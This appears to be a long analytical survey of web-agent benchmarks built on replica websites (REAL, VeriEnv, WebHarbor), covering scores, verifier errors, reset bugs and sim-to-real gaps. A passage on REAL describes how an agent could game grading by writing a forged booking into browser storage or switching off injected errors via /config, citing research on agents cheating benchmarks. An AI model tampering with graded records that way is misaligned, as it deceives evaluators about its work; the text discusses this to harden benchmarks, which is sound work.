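Garg and colleagues ran a range of models in a simple agent they built, and tested OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent as a complete system. The counts below are calculated from the percentages.

| Model or agent | Success rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking | 41.07% | 46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental | 38.39% | 43 |
| o3 | 34.82% | 39 |
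| DeepSeek V3 | 19.64% | 22 |
| o1 | 16.07% | 18 |
| GPT-4o | 14.29% | 16 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 12.50% | 14 |
| OpenAI Computer-Using Agent | 7.14% | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.79% | 2 |

With 112 tasks, the margin of error on a score near 40% is about nine percentage points, so Claude's three-task lead over Gemini is too small to show that it is better. People did far better than both models. In the conference version, Garg and colleagues report that people completed 96.42% of the tasks, with three minutes for each and no advance information about the sites.

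Scores depended on the harness here too. GPT-4o scored 14% with the simple agent. With two existing frameworks for building web agents, Stagehand and Browser Use, it scored about 20% and about 30%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking dropped from 41% with the simple agent to about 35% with Browser Use. Anthropic's own computer-use agent scored 42.90%. AGI, Inc. also tested its own unreleased agent on its benchmark, and according to Garg's announcement, that agent scored highest, at 45%.

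Garg and colleagues read the agents' runs and found two common failures. In the first, agents trusted their memory of what they had done over what the page showed. An agent asked to buy two items on Omnizon added one, clicked the wrong button for the other, and checked out with a single item in the cart, even though the cart was visible the whole time.

In the second failure, agents entered a part of the site they did not need and could not get out. On UDriver, an agent would start booking a ride correctly, open the menu for scheduling a later one, and then click irrelevant things in a loop instead of going back. This failure is harder to interpret than the Omnizon one because UDriver's way back may be less obvious than Uber's, which would make the replica part of the cause. It is impossible to tell without comparing the two menus.

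OpenAI's agent had the most surprising score, 7.14%. Garg and colleagues found that irrelevant details often distracted it and that it left out the final steps of several tasks. An agent that waits for the user's approval before paying or sending would also leave tasks unfinished, since a benchmark has no user to approve these steps. The score may therefore partly reflect a mismatch between the agent and the test. Garg also wrote in the announcement that agents often stopped for no clear reason, and that those working from screenshots sometimes clicked something other than what they had planned to click.

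### The second task set and newer scores

The software kit now contains two task sets, v1 and v2, for the same eleven sites. It runs v1 by default, so a score reported only as "REAL" could easily refer to the older set.

Amazon announced the general release of its web agent, Nova Act, in AWS's *Build agents to automate production UI workflows with Amazon Nova Act (GA)* (2025). An accompanying article, Amazon's *Building AI agents that actually work*, states that Nova Act performs better than other models on both versions of REAL. Amazon trained Nova Act by trial and error on its own replicas, including travel sites and customer databases. Success on REAL therefore shows that the agent's skills carry over from one set of replicas to another, which is weaker evidence than success on live sites.

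The newest scores come from the Stanford AIMS Lab's database *REAL*, which records results task by task. It covers 233 tasks, probably the original 112 plus 121 from the second set. Claude Sonnet 4.5 leads with 74.73%, while Nova Act has 63.52% and GPT-5 has 61.8%.

These numbers may overstate progress since April 2025. The database lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking at both 71.79% and 41.07%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro at both 67.82% and 38.39%. The lower figures are from the original paper. A gap of about 30 points for the same model must come mostly from something other than the model, such as the tasks, the harness or the grading.

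Missing results are one likely cause, because the database marks some combinations of model and task as unobserved. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score falls between 74.68% and 75.11%, the results for 174 and 175 successes on 233 tasks, so it cannot come from one attempt at each task. It would match 68 successes on 91 tasks. The scores of Nova Act and GPT-5 match 148 and 144 successes on the full set. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have had easier tasks, in which case its lead over Nova Act doesn't contradict Amazon's claim.

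The safest comparison is therefore between entries that cover the same tasks with the same harness, but the overall percentages don't show which entries those are. The leading entries are all models from 2025, and stronger models released since then might complete most of the remaining tasks.

### What browser storage gains and costs

Keeping the state in the browser makes trials independent. A thousand agents can use the same copy of Staynb at once without taking each other's rooms, because each sees only the bookings in its own browser. The tester resets the site by deleting a few stored entries or opening a new browser. A tester using WebArena needs a separate container for each agent to get the same independence.

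This design reduces functional fidelity. On the live Airbnb, another guest can book the flat while the agent is comparing prices, and the host can write back with a question. Staynb has no other users, so an agent never has to check whether a price has changed since it last looked or deal with an unexpected reply. The forced errors make up for some of this, but they cover only the problems the makers thought to include.

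AGI, Inc. hosts the replicas on the public internet through Vercel, a commercial provider. Testers can start within minutes, without a download as large as WebArena's images. But every score depends on the company keeping the sites online and unchanged. If a site goes down during a run, the outage may be counted as the agent's failure, and if someone repairs a page without announcing it, scores from before and after can't be compared. A laboratory that has cut its evaluations off from the live web, as Anthropic did in October 2026, can't use the hosted copies.

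REAL removes the risk of a real purchase on Amazon, but because its sites are publicly hosted, the agent also has an internet connection and can leave them. In one of Kara and colleagues' experiments, a deceptive link on REAL's pages sent agents to an unrelated public website. One agent that had been shopping on Omnizon continued its task there by typing "laptop" into the search box.

The most serious weakness is that the agent controls the browser where the verifier looks for evidence. REAL lets agents connect through the Chrome DevTools Protocol, an interface that can run any JavaScript inside a page. An agent could use a line or two of code to write the expected booking straight into localStorage. It could work out the right format from the site's code, which the browser has already downloaded. The verifier would then find the correct flat and dates and pass the agent, even if it had never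 opened the listing.

An agent that can only click and type on the page has no such route, so the risk depends on the harness. But even a simple agent can usually open any address, and could presumably visit /config during a task to switch off an error that hinders it. Garg and colleagues report no tampering of either kind. However, *BenchShield* (2026), a study of how agents cheat on benchmarks, found that the most common trigger among those the researchers classified was graded records that the agent could overwrite.

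AGI, Inc. checks leaderboard entries by hand, but a forged booking can look identical to a real one in the final records. Because the sites' data is fixed, a tester could check more reliably by repeating the agent's saved clicks and keystrokes in a new browser with the same settings and comparing the two final states. A booking the agent had written directly into storage would be missing from the replay's final state.

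## VeriEnv: websites rebuilt by a coding agent from screenshots

In VeriEnv, which Chae, Park and Ritter built at the Georgia Institute of Technology, a coding agent rebuilds named websites from screenshots, and no person writes code for each site. A replica costs $3.60 on average, so they could build far more than the eleven in REAL. Each replica keeps its records in a server database that only the verifier can query directly, so an agent can't forge a booking in browser storage, as it could in REAL. The coding agent has to guess much of how each site works, because a screenshot shows little beyond how a page looks.

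### From screenshots to a running site

The screenshots come from Mind2Web, a 2023 dataset of tasks on real websites. For each site, the coding agent receives one image of the landing page and several of other pages. The agent is the model GPT-5.2 running in Cursor's command-line tool, where it can write files and run programs. Chae and colleagues print the prompts, which take it through these steps:

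1. **Description.** The agent studies the screenshots and writes a detailed, structured description of the site in a text file.
2. **Pages, server and database.** It builds every page and feature in "full production quality", not as a mock-up. It has to fill the database with realistic records instead of a few dummy entries, and takes photographs from Unsplash, a library of stock images.
3. **Python interface.** It writes a set of functions through which another program can search the site's records.
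4. **Testing.** It runs the site, operates it through Playwright, a tool for controlling a browser, and repairs whatever fails. It repeats this until the site works.
5. **Scripts.** It writes `start_servers.sh`, which starts the site, and `reset_servers.sh`, which should return the database to its initial state.

For the third step, the prompt specifies an interface that covers logging in, but the paper's statement on risks describes one that excludes authentication, payments and personal information.

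After the first build, two further prompts tell the agent to look for bugs and then fix them. The paper's example is a replica of the website of the pharmacy chain CVS. In three bug reports from 7 January 2026, the agent noted that the home page lacked several sections, that a page about Covid tests had lost most of its questions and answers, and that the mobile version was only the desktop page stacked vertically. A debugging report from 22 minutes later lists fixes for other problems. The reset script had sometimes left an old server running, which stopped the new one from starting properly. The site also didn't keep users logged in, so the order history page always asked them to sign in again.

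The login fault would not show up in any screenshot, but the agent could recognise it from general knowledge of how logins work. This kind of testing can catch behaviour that would be wrong on any website, but it can't catch plausible behaviour that differs from the real CVS site.

A build takes 83.5 minutes on average and costs $3.60, which includes debugging and writing tasks. At that rate, 149 sites would take about 207 hours of agent time and cost $536. The choice of coding agent mattered. Claude's command-line tool and OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, often stopped before the site worked or before it had a Python interface. Two open-weight models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and GLM-4.7-Flash, struggled to diagnose layout faults. Newer coding agents may well do better.

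### What a screenshot cannot reveal

In the notation introduced earlier, a screenshot is a single observation *O*(*s*). From a handful of them, the coding agent has to write the whole transition rule *T*, which determines what happens after every click.

For example, a building with several flats usually has a range of rents, so when the live site sorts apartments by price, it might use the lowest rent or the highest. It might put buildings with no published rent at the end or leave them out, and it might keep paid listings at the top regardless of price. A screenshot of the default results doesn't show which of these rules the site follows. The same goes for how long a cart holds an item, which coupons can be combined, and what happens when a user enters an invalid postcode.

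The coding agent fills these gaps with common practice, and perhaps with whatever GPT-5.2 learned about the site in training. Its search for bugs does not correct wrong guesses, because it compares the replica with the same screenshots. Xie and colleagues similarly object that screenshots and a model's prior knowledge can omit relationships between states. Chae and colleagues accept that their replicas are not identical to the originals, but argue that they keep the functional structure that training needs.

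Recordings of people using a site would give the coding agent more information than screenshots, because they show what follows each action. *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft system that uses such recordings. People carry out tasks on the target site, and a coding agent turns the recordings into a specification and a replica. People then review the replica, typically three to five times, and report dead buttons and inconsistent behaviour. This takes human time that VeriEnv avoids, and it still reveals only the rules that someone happened to trigger.

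Screenshots also reveal little about the thousands of records behind a page, so the coding agent has to invent them. On the replica of Discogs, a marketplace for music, one trending release is "Open-architected maximized Local Area Network" by the Chavez Trio, the kind of title a random text generator produces. A web agent can still read the title, but it can't use its knowledge of music, as it could on the live site.

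Some replicas are also out of date. A task for the Coursera replica concerns a conference in 2023, and the Google Finance replica shows the S&P 500 at 3,746.49, roughly its level in late 2022. Sites that serve video or documents, such as YouTube and arXiv, are harder to rebuild. Chae and colleagues suggest using placeholder files, which would keep the buttons working but rule out tasks about the files' contents.

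### How VeriEnv writes a task and its verifier

Once a replica runs, a language model writes 50 tasks for it. Each task comes with a short validation program that works out the answer through the Python interface. If the program finds no well-defined answer, the system discards the task.

One task for the replica of apartments.com is to sort the listings in Columbus, Ohio, by price from low to high and give the first listing's name and minimum monthly rent. The validation program does this without opening a page. It queries the interface for listings that match "Columbus, OH", sorted by ascending price and limited to one result, and returns that listing's name and lowest rent. In the paper's worked example, the name is Reed-Hill Apartments. The system then builds a verifier that passes an answer only if it includes that name.

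Let *D*₀ be the database when the system writes the task, and let *g* be the validation program. The expected answer is *g*(*D*₀). The verifier returns 1 if the agent's answer *a* contains *g*(*D*₀) and 0 otherwise.

The validation program *g* gets its answer from the replica's own code, so it can confirm that a task is consistent with the replica but can't detect differences between the replica and the original site. For example, if the coding agent made the replica sort by the highest rent in each building, the page and *g* could both use that rule. The verifier would then accept an answer that would be wrong on the live site.

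Having access to the database also doesn't guarantee a thorough check. Chae and colleagues list about thirty example tasks with their verifiers, and all of these verifiers look only at the text of the agent's answer. If the list gives the checks in full, some are easy to satisfy by accident or without doing the work:

- On the Instacart replica, the agent has to find the price of a bag of basmati rice. The verifier looks for the product's name, which is already in the request.
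- On the Adopt a Pet replica, the agent has to count the results after filtering for cats. The verifier looks for "2", and a plain text search would also find that in "12" or "20".
- On the Best Buy replica, the agent has to sign in, save two products and report how many it has saved. The verifier expects "2", so an agent that saved nothing could pass by guessing.

In the Best Buy task, a second check could have confirmed that the two products were in the user's saved items. That check would have used a replica's main advantage over a live site.

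### How a reset can make a correct answer count as wrong

VeriEnv's most common verifier error, a reset that changes the records, comes from how the coding agent fills the replicas' databases. It typically uses a program that draws names, prices and ratings at random. The program starts from a number called the random seed, which always produces the same records when reused. (The seed database is the finished set of records, not this number.) If the reset script runs the program again without fixing the random seed, it produces different records, such as a new set of apartments.

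The apartments.com task may have suffered from this. In a separate table, Chae and colleagues give its answer as The Charles at Bexley, at $2,938, instead of Reed-Hill Apartments. They don't explain the difference, and two separate builds of the site could also have caused it. But if a reset did, a trial would go like this:

1. The system writes the task while Reed-Hill Apartments is the cheapest listing in Columbus, and the verifier stores that name.
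2. A trial ends, and the reset script empties the database and fills it with new random values.
3. The Charles at Bexley is now the cheapest listing, at $2,938.
4. In the next trial, the agent searches for Columbus, sorts by price, reads the top listing correctly and answers "The Charles at Bexley, $2,938".
5. The verifier looks for "Reed-Hill Apartments", doesn't find it and returns 0.

The new database is *D*₁, so the correct answer is now *g*(*D*₁), but the verifier still checks for *g*(*D*₀). An agent that had kept the old answer from an earlier trial would pass without looking at the page.

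Rerunning the validation programs updates the expected answer, but the records still differ between trials. One trial might have a single cheapest listing, while another has two tied for the lowest rent. This variety does little harm in training and may even help, but a tester comparing two agents would do better to save the database once and restore that copy before every trial.

During training, a verifier does more damage by accepting wrong answers than by rejecting correct ones, because the model then trains on the wrong answers. Rejecting correct answers mostly wastes effort, since the system throws away good attempts.

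### What four graduate students found

The four graduate students, who had computer science backgrounds, rated the replicas, tasks and verifiers. Two reviewed one set of 15 items, and the other two reviewed another 15.

On average, 90% of the functions that the students tried worked. Navigation and forms worked every time, login 95% of the time, signup 94%, filters 88% and search 81%. A simple average of these six figures would be 93%, so the 90% probably gives more weight to functions that more of the sites have. Many tasks begin with a search, so an agent may fail because the site's search is broken and not because the agent made a mistake.

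The students judged that an agent could carry out 90% of the tasks as written. Their figure of 76% for correct verifiers is based on only 30 items, so the true share could plausibly be from about 61% to 91%. Even at 91%, verifier errors would be too common for a benchmark that has to distinguish agents whose scores differ by a few points.

The replicas scored 4.7 out of 5 for appearance. The instructions for reviewers list only the replica's address, the task and the verifier's code as materials, with no picture of the original site. A replica earned the top mark if it resembled a real website and had at most two very minor visual flaws. The rating therefore measures how polished the replicas look rather than how closely they match the originals, so a CVS home page with half its sections missing could still score 5.

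The working functions have the same limitation. A search "works correctly" if it returns sensible results without errors, whether or not the live site would return the same ones. In a later comparison using different tests, Xie and colleagues found that five VeriEnv replicas passed 21 of 33.

### Failed builds, and three different site counts

The coding agent failed to produce a usable replica for 39 of 136 candidate sites, or 29%. In most of these cases, either the agent never wrote a script to start the servers or the system could not generate tasks for the site.

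The main causes of errors in sites that ran were port conflicts and faulty permissions between the pages and the server. A port is a numbered channel through which a program receives network traffic, and two programs can't share one. Chae and colleagues ran more than 100 sites on a single machine, and they expect that giving each site its own container would prevent most of the conflicts. The permissions problem arises because browsers block a page from calling a server at a different address unless that server allows it.

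All these faults stop a site from running or the system from writing tasks for it, so they are easy to notice. A replica that runs but uses the wrong sorting rule would still pass the filter. The 71% of sites that passed were therefore usable, but nobody had shown that they were accurate.

Chae and colleagues give three counts of their websites. The full collection has 149 sites and 7,400 tasks. Of the 136 candidate sites that entered the filter, 39 failed, and the agents trained on the 97 that passed. They don't explain the difference between 149 and 136.

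The paper mentions leaving out sites that overlap with the benchmarks' test sets, which could explain the difference between 149 and 136. But the two counts may also come from different batches, since the paper reports about 50 tasks for each of the 149 sites, while some of the 136 failed because they had no tasks. For the training results, the relevant number is 97.

### Training on the replicas

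Chae and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct, using rejection fine-tuning. Each model attempted the tasks many times on the replicas, then learned to imitate only the attempts that passed the verifier.

VeriEnv tested the models on WebArena-Lite, a selection of 165 tasks from WebArena, and on live websites with Online-Mind2Web. Some live sites blocked the agents, which left 220 of the 300 Online-Mind2Web tasks usable.

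| Benchmark and model | Before training | After training | Gain in points | Extra tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena-Lite, Qwen3-4B | 7.88% | 13.94% | 6.06 | 10 |
| WebArena-Lite, LLaMA-3.2-3B | 3.03% | 12.73% | 9.70 | 16 |
| Online-Mind2Web, Qwen3-4B | 13.18% | 20.45% | 7.27 | 16 |
| Online-Mind2Web, LLaMA-3.2-3B | 11.36% | 24.55% | 13.19 | 29 |

The paper's text gives LLaMA's gain on WebArena-Lite as 9.09 points. This must be an error, because 12.73 minus 3.03 is 9.70, which is also the gain listed in the paper's table and on Chae and colleagues' project page.

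LLaMA's gains are well beyond what chance would produce. Qwen's are closer to the margin of error. Its improvement on the live sites came mainly from medium-difficulty tasks, where its success rate rose from 9.41% to 23.53%. Its success rate on hard tasks fell from 11.63% to 6.98%, but those percentages fit a drop from five tasks to three, which could easily be chance. On WebArena's shop, both models completed only two of 46 tasks after training, even though many of VeriEnv's replicas are of shops.

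Chae and colleagues also trained the models on the Agent Data Protocol, a collection of existing datasets for agents. LLaMA trained on this collection scored 24.09% on the live sites, one task fewer than with VeriEnv. They attribute that result to overlap with the benchmark, since the collection includes Mind2Web. On WebArena-Lite, where they expected no such advantage, VeriEnv led by six tasks. Training on the collection made Qwen slightly worse on both benchmarks.

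Performance generally rose as the researchers added more replicas, which suggests that variety helps. But they did not train a model, for comparison, on websites that a coding agent had invented without screenshots. Weblica's generated sites, which copy no particular company, also improved performance on live websites. VeriEnv's gains may therefore come mainly from practice on many working sites with automatic grading, rather than from each replica's resemblance to its original.

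The trained models remained weak by 2026 standards. By June, Awadallah and colleagues had a 4-billion-parameter model that completed 57.3% of the tasks in Online-Mind2Web. Their model was built on a newer base model and trained on far more data, most of it from live websites, so the difference is weak evidence about the quality of VeriEnv's replicas.

### Is the gap smaller for websites than for robots?

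Robots trained in simulation often do worse in the real world because the simulated friction, weights or sensor readings are slightly wrong. Chae and colleagues argue that the gap between simulation and reality is much smaller for websites, provided that the replica faithfully reproduces the site's functions and state transitions.

There are good reasons to expect this. A website is software, so another program can in principle match its behaviour exactly. A click either lands on a button or misses it, so a small error in a page's spacing rarely changes the result, whereas a small error in simulated friction can make a robot fall. But the argument assumes that the replica has the same transition rule as the live site, which removes most of the gap by definition. Screenshots don't reveal that rule, so we can't assume that VeriEnv's replicas share it.

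Testing the claim would require running the same agent on the same tasks in both places. If it succeeds on a share *p*_R of them on the replica and *p*_L on the live site, the gap is *p*_R − *p*_L. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for internet-connected physical devices, not robots or websites. An agent trained in simulation attempted its task there, then in a system with real-world inputs, and finally in the full physical system. The paper reports a gap of 11.6 on its own performance scale and calls it severe.

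Chae and colleagues do not report any agent's scores on both a copy and its original site. In one experiment, they used WebArena's sites as stand-ins for live ones. The coding agent rebuilt the sites, and web agents trained only on the copies. These agents' success rates rose over successive rounds of training, by more than those of agents trained on the original sites with a model judge. Testing each agent on both the copies and the originals would have directly measured the gap in performance between them, without the blocking and content drift of the live web.

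The training gains in the table are evidence that improvement on replicas transfers to live sites, but they don't measure how much success rates differ between the two. Suppose training raises an agent's success rate from 70% to 80% on a replica and from 50% to 60% on the live site. All of the improvement transferred, but the replica still overstates the agent's success rate by 20 percentage points.

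The best evidence that training on a close copy of a website helps on the original comes from Awadallah and colleagues. They built replicas of Allrecipes, Apple, Hugging Face and GitHub with their method of recordings and human review, trained a 9-billion-parameter model on them, and tested it on the four live sites. Its success rate was 83.4%, against 73.4% for a model trained only on a small amount of data from unrelated sites. It did better than that model on all four sites, by 5 to 13.5 points. Some of the gain could come from the additional training rather than from the replicas' resemblance to the live sites, since the comparison model had less data.

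The improvement came despite differences in layout, advertisements, delays and changing content, which supports the view that an agent can tolerate many small mismatches. *WebForge* (2026), a benchmark of generated websites, takes a more cautious approach and adds pop-ups, cookie notices and network delays to make its sites more like live ones.

Resemblance between training and test sites probably matters to some degree. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) checked generated websites for errors before training agents on them, and compared the results with training on unchecked sites. The full method raised success by 16.5 points on MiniWoB++, a set of short exercises with buttons and forms, and by 14.2 on WebShop, a simulated store, but by only 6.2 on tasks from WebArena. The researchers note that the first two benchmarks are more similar in structure to the training sites.

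Robots may well face a larger gap than web agents do, but none of these experiments compares the two. Even the Microsoft experiment gives success rates only for the live versions of its four sites, so it can't show how far a score on the replicas would have overstated the agent's ability.

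## WebHarbor: 153 sites rebuilt around tasks and checked by people

WebHarbor is a suite of 153 replicas of named websites. Coding agents built them, and volunteers checked them against the originals. WebHarbor's coding agent explores the live site in a browser, whereas VeriEnv's had only a few screenshots. Reviewers then send the replica back for repairs until they approve it. *WebHarbor* also compares four agents' scores on replicas with their scores on the live versions of the same sites, which the work on REAL and VeriEnv did not do.

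### Why the tasks decide what gets built

WebHarbor's builders start from the tasks, because copying all of a site like Amazon is "neither tractable nor necessary", according to the project's web page, *Evolving GUI Web Agent Environments*. Each task determines the pages where the agent starts and finishes, the items and details it must be able to see, the actions it must take, and the lasting changes it should make to the stored data.

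In one Airbnb task, for example, the agent logs in as a user called Bob and compares the two cheapest cultural tours in New York by price, minimum age and activity level. It then books the cheaper one for three guests on the first available date and reports the confirmation code. To support this task, the replica needs a login page, a search that filters tours by category, detail pages with minimum ages and activity levels, a booking form and a confirmation page, but not the pages where hosts manage their earnings. Its database needs Bob's account, a selection of New York tours with dates, and somewhere to store the booking.

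The sites come from WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web. For WebVoyager's 15 sites, the team started with the benchmark's 643 existing tasks. Online-Mind2Web's tasks mostly involve finding information, so the team kept the sites and wrote new tasks. People listed each site's main functions, a language model turned those functions into candidate tasks, and people revised the results. Of the suite's 3,518 tasks, 1,117 require a login and 1,253 change stored data. About 65% of all tasks are still mainly searches for information.

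### From live site to frozen database

The coding agent works through five stages, each with its own prompt.

In the first stage, the agent **clones** the site. It opens the live site in a real browser and records the menus, listings, detail pages, search and forms. It also downloads logos and photographs, or finds similar ones in public sources. The finished suite has 201,946 images, compared with 56 across CUA-Gym's 98 sites. The agent then writes a web application with an SQLite database, in which every visible filter, tab and form must do something. The prompt asks the agent to capture forms that change data, but not what the live site does after someone submits one. For bookings and purchases, the agent therefore has to rely largely on its general knowledge, as VeriEnv's agent did.

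Next, it **designs 15 to 20 tasks** per site. They have to cover the site's main functions, and three to five must take at least five steps. At least two should be ambiguous. For instance, if the user has three payment cards and hasn't said which to use, the agent should ask instead of guessing.

In the third stage, the coding agent **extends** the replica by attempting every task in a browser. When something is missing, such as a page, a record or a working button, the agent adds it, resets the database and repeats the whole task. It may not send requests directly to the server, because that would skip the checks a page makes before submitting a form.

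The fourth stage **hardens** the tasks so that an agent can't pass them by luck or by reading an answer exposed on the site.

The last stage freezes the seed database, which normally holds 50 to 200 main items and four user accounts with past orders, saved items and addresses. Tasks that depend on relative dates get a fixed reference date.

The prompt for this stage also requires search to rank items by how many words they share with the query. This fixed a problem seen on one early replica, where "Boston Celtic players" returned nothing because the search required every word to match. But it also makes search work in much the same way on the replicas of Amazon and ESPN. The live Amazon mixes in paid listings and has its own ranking rules, so the replica may put a different product first. Many tasks begin with a search, so this loss of functional fidelity could affect a large part of the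 suite.

### Testing that a reset changes nothing

SQLite usually keeps a whole database in one file, so the system resets a replica by replacing the working file with a copy of the frozen one. The builders then test the reset by computing a fingerprint of each file with the standard program `md5sum`. The fingerprints must match, which in practice means the files are identical byte for byte.

A fresh copy may not match, because the site's program runs its seeding functions whenever it starts, and a badly written function may add the same users or products again. According to WebHarbor's *Contributor Guide*, even a function that saves nothing new can break the match, because saving alters the file's bookkeeping data. The cause is probably a counter near the beginning of the file, which, as SQLite's *Database File Format* explains, normally goes up each time a program finishes modifying the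 database. Each seeding function must therefore first check whether the records exist and stop immediately if they do.

No agent would notice a different counter, but comparing bytes takes one short command and also catches every difference that does matter, such as a duplicate user or a new random price. This check could have exposed the faulty resets behind VeriEnv's most common verifier error. As the opposite test, the builders save something through the website, restart the site without resetting it, and check that the change is still there.

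The comparison covers only the database file. Browser cookies could also carry over between trials, so every task starts in a fresh browser. Each reset also restores any mistakes in the frozen database.

The project page advertises resets in milliseconds, but the paper reports an average of 6.7 seconds, which includes the time spent transferring data and managing the isolated copies of the site.

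### Answer leaks and near misses

Coding agents often make tasks too easy. If a task is to buy an iPhone 17, the coding agent may build a shop that sells only one phone. WebHarbor's *Reviewer Guide* gives further examples of answer leaks, in which the site reveals the answer before the web agent has done the work. In one, the task is to find a camera with a certain zoom, but the product's name includes the zoom. In another, the task is to count the courses in a category, but the page heading reads "4 courses".

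To make a task harder, the coding agent moves the deciding details from the results list to the product pages. It also adds near misses, items of the right kind that fail exactly one condition. Each task needs at least five near misses, and no more than half of the results may meet every condition.

Suppose the task is to buy a red electric kettle that holds at least 1.7 litres, costs less than 40 euros, has at least 4 stars and is in stock. A hardened shop might offer these six:

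| Kettle | Colour | Litres | Price | Stars | In stock | Condition it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Red | 1.7 | €36 | 4.4 | Yes | None |
| B | Blue | 1.7 | €34 | 4.5 | Yes | Colour |
| C | Red | 1.2 | €29 | 4.6 | Yes | Capacity |
| D | Red | 1.7 | €46 | 4.7 | Yes | Price |
| E | Red | 1.8 | €33 | 3.6 | Yes | Rating |
| F | Red | 1.7 | €35 | 4.3 | No | Stock |

If the shop sold only kettle A, an agent could pass by clicking the only result. With six kettles, a random choice passes one time in six. An agent that checks everything except the rating is left with A and E. It fails if it picks the cheaper one. The tester can also see from the agent's order which condition it overlooked.

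Hardening can make a replica less faithful. Real shops often put a kettle's capacity in its name, and course sites often display the number of results. The hardening prompt allows such details in names if the live site uses them to identify products, but the guide for contributors makes no exception. A replica without these details tests careful reading better, but it may be harder than the live site in this respect, even though its small catalogue makes it easier in others.

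### What the reviewers found

The project involved 57 people from 26 institutions and took about five months. Contributors chose the sites and directed the coding agents. Reviewers opened each replica beside the live site, carried out every task from start to finish and described the defects for a coding agent to fix. They also wrote the verifiers. Each site went through two to three rounds of review on average, at one to two hours per round. That is roughly 300 to 900 hours of review for all 153 sites, which VeriEnv's automatic method avoids.

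A pilot study of 26 sites shows why the team thought this worthwhile. Thirteen had visual defects, such as images that didn't match their descriptions, and 14 had broken or shallow interactions, such as buttons that did nothing. In the reviewer guide, the team also warns about checkout forms that accept any input. A coding agent can easily miss this fault because its own test purchase goes through.

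The team doesn't report how many defects remained after review, but some did. When Xie and colleagues tested five of the sites, WebHarbor's replicas passed 76.7% of interaction tests. That was more than WebAnything's versions passed, although WebHarbor's looked less like the originals. Some of the failures may involve functions that no WebHarbor task needed.

The reviewers were all volunteers on the project's author list, and reviewing five sites was enough to earn a place on it. Authorship gave them a reason to do the work, but also a stake in the suite's success.

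### The 306-task test

For its benchmark, the team set aside 30 whole sites and a fifth of the tasks on the other 123. It ran five models on these tasks and kept the tasks where the verifier and a model judge agreed in most runs. It then took at most two tasks per site, which left 306.

| Model | Harness | Passed by verifier | Passed by model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Screenshots and mouse | 86.7% | 95.4% |
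| GPT-6 Astra | OpenCode | 83.0% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | Screenshots and mouse | 26.9% | 27.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenCode | 79.7% | 90.7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Screenshots and mouse | 36.8% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | OpenCode | 57.4% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Screenshots and mouse | 26.4% | 37.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenCode | 1.0% | 1.3% |

GPT-5.5 scores within about three points of GPT-6 Astra with OpenCode, but 60 points behind it with the screenshot harness, where it also scores lower than the much smaller Qwen model. A tester who had used only the screenshot harness would have badly underestimated GPT-5.5. GPT-6 Astra does well with both, so the screenshot harness works, but GPT-5.5 evidently has some difficulty with it that has little to do with the websites.

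GPT-6 Astra exceeds 95% only under the model judge. The verifiers, which decide the official result, marked about 40 of the 306 tasks as failed with the first harness and about 50 with the second. The *WebHarbor* paper incorrectly states that Astra exceeds 95% "under both measures", and on that basis describes the test as saturated for the strongest models.

Before each trial, WebHarbor stores a copy of the database where the agent can't alter it. The verifier compares this copy with the final database and counts any change to an unrelated record as a failure. This fixes two problems in REAL, where an agent could pass after forging the graded records or booking a second flat by mistake. Some verifiers also check which pages the agent visited, so they might reject a correct answer found on an unexpected page.

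The model judge passed more attempts than the verifier for every combination of model and harness, so either the verifiers are too strict or the judge is too lenient. The two agreed on 87% to 99.6% of trials, which the team takes as evidence that the test is reliable. But high agreement was likely whether or not the verdicts were right, because the team had selected the tasks for this agreement, partly with the same models, and let the judge read the verifier's code and verdict.

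### Four agents on replicas and on live sites

To find out whether replica scores reflect performance on the live web, the team compared four agents on WebVoyager's 15 sites:

| Agent | Live sites | Replicas | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchard-4B | 74.1% | 78.5% | +4.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 66.4% | 76.4% | +10.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 55.9% | 74.7% | +18.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 52.6% | 62.8% | +10.2 |

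The four agents rank in the same order on the replicas and the live sites. Four agents can finish in 24 different orders, so two unrelated tests would produce matching orders by chance about 4% of the time. The match is moderate evidence that the replicas measure something similar to the live sites. The team also reports that all six pairs of agents kept their order and that the rank correlation is 1.0, but both results follow from the matching order and add no evidence. The ordinary correlation between the scores is 0.80. With only four agents, unrelated scores would give a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about 20% of the time.

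The gap between the first and third agents is 18.2 points on the live sites but only 3.8 points on the replicas. If each replica score comes from all 643 tasks, the margin of error on a difference between two of these agents is almost five points, so the replicas can't reliably separate the top three. The weakest agent on the live sites was also clearly the weakest on the replicas, but with four agents, that match would happen by chance one time in four.

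The team attributes the higher replica scores to the absence of blocked and outdated tasks, but this is probably only part of the explanation. Three of the four live scores also appear in *OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a paper about training agents on live websites. *OpenWebRL* used a browser service that solves CAPTCHAs and a 595-task version of WebVoyager in which other researchers had already removed impossible tasks and updated old ones. Since these measures had already removed most of the blocking and content drift, some of the remaining gap may come from the replicas' smaller catalogues or from differences in grading.

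Whatever the cause, the gap varies too much between agents for a fixed discount to turn a replica score into a live one.

### Extended replicas that gave lower scores

A team at Microsoft extended the same 15 replicas and got the opposite result. *Mage-VL-Cowork* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that operates a computer through both the screen and typed commands. To test the model's browsing, the team added the pages, controls and records that the replicas still lacked for WebVoyager's 643 tasks, including filter panels, date pickers and working maps.

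The WebHarbor team filled the databases mainly with public data. Sports results came from ESPN, map data from OpenStreetMap, and other records from sources such as Stack Exchange, web archives and library-style catalogues. Where a record had no description or picture, a model generated one to match the real details. The team marked these generated fields and kept them separate from the facts that verifiers check. Because most of the data is real, an agent can use what it knows about real teams or places, which it can't do on VeriEnv's copy of Discogs.

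The table compares scores on these extended replicas with published scores on the live websites. The live scores for the two general-purpose Qwen models come from Yang and colleagues, and the rest of the table comes from *Mage-VL-Cowork*.

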